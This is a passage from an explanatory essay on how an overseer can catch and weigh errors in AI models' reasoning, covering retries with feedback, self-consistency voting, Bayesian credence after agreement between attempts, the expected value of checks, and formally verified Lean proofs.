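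The models' confidence ratings did not help to find the errors. Their average rating for the first wrong step was between 95 and 100 per cent.

Training on artificial mistakes may not help much either. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) borrows an idea from self-driving cars, which learn to steer back into their lane after an artificial nudge. The researchers inserted errors into the working for multiplication and Sudoku problems and trained very small models to flag and correct them. On Sudoku, a Qwen model detected 94 per cent of the inserted errors but only 8 per cent of errors that a model had made naturally. On multiplication, it detected 78 per cent of the natural errors and corrected 40 per cent. Sometimes it flagged a mistake and then repeated it.

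### Showing the model its error

As Theron recounts, Huang and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback and often did worse when asked to reconsider their answers. Tyen and colleagues found in the same year that models couldn't locate their own reasoning errors but could correct them once someone pointed out the faulty step. Later reasoning models do correct themselves, as the experiments with planted errors showed, but outside feedback can still improve their answers.

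In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang and colleagues had Nemotron retry the competition problem for each of the 877 traces in which the jury had found a defect. In one version, the model saw the problem, its old trace and the numbers of the defective steps. In the other, it also saw the jury's view of what was wrong with each of those steps and how serious the defect was. In both versions, they told the model to solve the problem from scratch and not to assume that the other steps were correct.

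| | First attempt | Retry, told where the defects were | Retry, also told what was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers among the 877 | 57.6% | 71.2% | 76.2% |
| Wrong answers corrected, out of 372 | – | 146 | 181 |
| Right answers lost, out of 505 | – | 27 | 18 |

The explanations helped, although some included the correct value, which the model may have just copied. It is less clear how much the feedback helped overall, because nobody had the model retry the problems without feedback. A model that gets 80 per cent of these problems right on average would correct some of its wrong answers just by trying again.

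Even with full explanations, the retries didn't reach that 80 per cent average, probably because flagged traces come disproportionately from harder problems. Seeing the old working may also have made the retries less accurate. Overseers will overestimate a second attempt at a flagged question if they assume it is as reliable as the model is overall.

She also shouldn't replace the old answer with the new one automatically, since the retries spoiled 4 to 5 per cent of the right answers. If she can make only a few retries, the severity of the defect is a useful guide to which traces to choose. Retrying only the 338 traces with a "fatal" defect, with full explanations, raised accuracy across all 1,920 traces from 80.0 to 85.3 per cent. Retrying all 877 raised it to 88.5 per cent, so about two fifths of the retries produced about three fifths of the gain.

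### Sampling new attempts

The overseer can also have the model answer the question several times without seeing its earlier working, then take the most common answer. This method, called self-consistency, became popular because different attempts often make different mistakes but reach the same right answer. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (Mehta, 2026) cites an early result in which accuracy on school word problems rose from 56.5 per cent with one attempt to 74.4 per cent with a vote among 40.

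Mehta tried the method with newer models on 100 problems of the same kind. With five attempts each, GPT-5.2 improved from 78 to 90 per cent, while Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 78 to 74.3 per cent, a drop of about four problems that could be due to chance. But voting can reduce accuracy on questions where the model's most common answer is wrong, because it discards the occasional correct attempt.

Voting can also combine steps from several traces. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, build on the observation that a flawed step tends to appear in only one trace, while sound steps recur. Their method generates five traces, removes steps that have little in common with the rest, and writes a new trace from what remains. It improved accuracy on logic and mathematics problems. Giving models the right answer had no consistent effect on the quality of their reasoning,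 so an overseer who supplies the conclusion and asks for a better argument may not get one.

These methods work only if the attempts make different mistakes. Suppose an overseer's credence in an answer is 0.22, as it was after a confirmed error in the physics traces, and a second attempt gives the same answer. Let q be her credence before the second attempt, a the chance that the second attempt agrees if the first answer is right, and c the chance that it agrees if the first answer is wrong. Then

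credence after agreement = qa / (qa + (1 − q)c)

Of 1,000 such answers, 220 are right and 780 are wrong. If a, the chance that the second attempt agrees with a right answer, is 0.65, it agrees with 143 of the 220. If c, the chance that it repeats the same wrong answer, is 0.05, it also agrees with 39 of the 780, and her credence rises from 0.22 to 143/182, or 0.79. If c is 0.5, it agrees with 390 of the wrong answers, and her credence rises only to 143/533, or 0.27. If c is also 0.65, agreement is no evidence and her credence stays at 0.22.

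On yes-or-no questions, two wrong answers always match. If the second attempt has a 65 per cent chance of being right whether or not the first was right, c is 0.35, and agreement raises her credence only from 0.22 to 0.34.

More attempts don't solve the problem if they share a cause of error. Suppose half of the wrong answers come from a misreading that the model repeats every time, and the other half from slips that it never repeats. Suppose also that whenever the first answer is right, most later attempts agree with it. If she runs 100 more attempts and most of them agree with the first answer, she can rule out a slip but not the misreading, so her credence that the answer is right should be 220/610, or 0.36.

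Agreement is also weaker evidence because flagged questions are difficult. If the second attempt is right only 40 per cent of the time on such questions, agreement raises her credence to 0.69 instead of 0.79, with c still at 0.05. Difficulty matters even more when the two attempts disagree. Her credence in the new answer should be 0.62 if second attempts are right 65 per cent of the time, but only 0.36 if they are right 40 per cent of the time. At 0.36, the new answer is probably wrong, though it is still more likely to be right than the old one.

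To make attempts more independent, the overseer should change whatever probably caused the error. For an arithmetic slip, a fresh run of the same model may be enough. If the model misunderstood the question, she should reword it or give it to a different model. If the model used a wrong figure from a document, every model that reads the document will use the same figure, so she needs another source. In each case she should withhold the old working and answer. Courts sometimes send a case to a different judge for a similar reason, because the new judge has no earlier ruling to defend.

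A second argument may also be wrong, for a different reason. In 1880 the physicist Peter Guthrie Tait published another proof of the four-colour theorem, which relied on an assumption that Kempe hadn't made. Tait's proof was also flawed, though someone in 1885 could have felt reassured by having two different proofs. Both men knew what they were trying to prove and could keep adjusting their arguments until they reached it. Their agreement was therefore much weaker evidence than agreement between two people who calculate a number without knowing what it should be.

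### How much is a check worth?

A fresh run of a model may cost almost nothing, but an expert's time or a laboratory test can be expensive. To decide whether a check is worth paying for, the overseer can compare what she would do with and without it. Let G be the gain from using a right answer and L the loss from using a wrong one, both measured against not using the answer.

Without a check, using the answer is worth qG − (1 − q)L on average, and rejecting it is worth nothing. She should use the answer if the first figure is above zero. A perfect check would let her use it only when it is right, which is worth qG. If she would otherwise have rejected the answer, the check adds qG. If she would otherwise have used it, the check saves her the expected loss, (1 − q)L. Therefore

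value of a perfect check = the smaller of qG and (1 − q)L

Suppose a workshop can take on a contract for steel rods, and a model has calculated the length to cut them. The workshop would earn 10,000 euros if the length is right and waste steel and labour worth 50,000 euros if it is wrong. Turning the contract down would cost nothing. A trial assembly would cost 3,000 euros and show whether the calculated length fits, but not what the right length is.

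| Credence in the length (q) | Expected gain, qG | Expected loss, (1 − q)L | Value of a perfect check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | €2,200 | €39,000 | €2,200 |
| 0.79 | €7,900 | €10,500 | €7,900 |
| 0.95 | €9,500 | €2,500 | €2,500 |

At a credence of 0.22, the trial assembly costs more than it is worth, so the workshop should reject the length without testing it. At 0.95, it should cut the rods without a test. The test is most valuable when using the answer and rejecting it look about equally good, here at a credence of 0.83.

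A cheap check can show when an expensive one is worth paying for. Suppose an answer has a 0.22 chance of being right, and the overseer runs a fresh attempt that costs a few cents and repeats wrong answers 5 per cent of the time. In 1,000 such cases, the two attempts would agree 182 times, and 143 of those answers would be right. Paying for a trial assembly only when the attempts agree would cost 546,000 euros and confirm lengths worth 1.43 million, a profit of about 880 euros for each of the 1,000 cases. Testing every length would cost 3 million euros and bring in only 2.2 million.

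An independent calculation can be worth more than a check, because it may supply the right answer as well as reject the wrong one. If the workshop would otherwise turn the contract down, an engineer who is certain to find the right length is worth up to 10,000 euros to it, however doubtful the model's figure is. If the credence in that figure is 0.22, the engineer is worth over four times as much as a perfect check.

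Real checks make mistakes, so these figures are upper limits. They also depend on estimates of G and L, and in medicine or engineering the loss may include injuries, which are hard to put a price on. A rough estimate is often enough, because another attempt costs only a few cents and even a small expected benefit usually justifies it.

### Proofs that a computer checks

Many mathematicians were uneasy about Appel and Haken's proof of the four-color theorem because it relied on a computer to work through far more cases than a person could check by hand. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the theorem. A formal proof expresses every definition and step in a language with exact rules, and a small program called a kernel confirms that each step follows them, so nobody has to trust whoever or whatever wrote the proof.

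On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a formal language. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) also reported computer checks that confirmed it.

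Suppose a reader now finds a false step in a plain-English explanation of the proof. This doesn't affect the theorem, because the kernel checked the formal steps without using that explanation. For the same reason, mistakes in the model's chain of thought don't matter, and neither does whether it described how the model really found the proof. In the formula for agreement, a sound formal check makes c practically zero, since a false statement can't pass. Credence in the formal statement then rises to nearly 1, even if it started at 0.22.

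The informal account still matters to anyone who wants to understand the proof or use its ideas elsewhere. It may also describe a stronger result than the formal proof establishes, such as one about all numbers when the proof covers only some.

People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it does. For example, Lean defines 1 divided by 0 as 0. If a problem asks for a number x that satisfies some condition on 1/x, and whoever translates it into Lean forgets to exclude zero, a model could answer x = 0 and the kernel would accept it, even though it doesn't solve the original problem. The reader also has to confirm that the proof doesn't assume extra axioms or leave a step unfinished, but Lean can report both automatically.

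This check is fairly easy for the Riemann hypothesis. The formal statement takes only a few lines, and Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained it before Alpöge released the proof, so whoever wrote the statement couldn't have adjusted it to make the proof work.

Four days after OpenAI released its manuscripts, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that 42 per cent of the results had complete Lean proofs, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. For those results, a reader can compare the formal statement and its definitions with the problem instead of searching the argument for errors. This is usually much quicker, though it may take a specialist. The other results still need someone to check the argument itself.

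Outside mathematics, a formal proof can settle only part of a question. It could show that the length of the steel rods follows from the dimensions on the drawing, but someone still has to measure the building to check that those dimensions are right.
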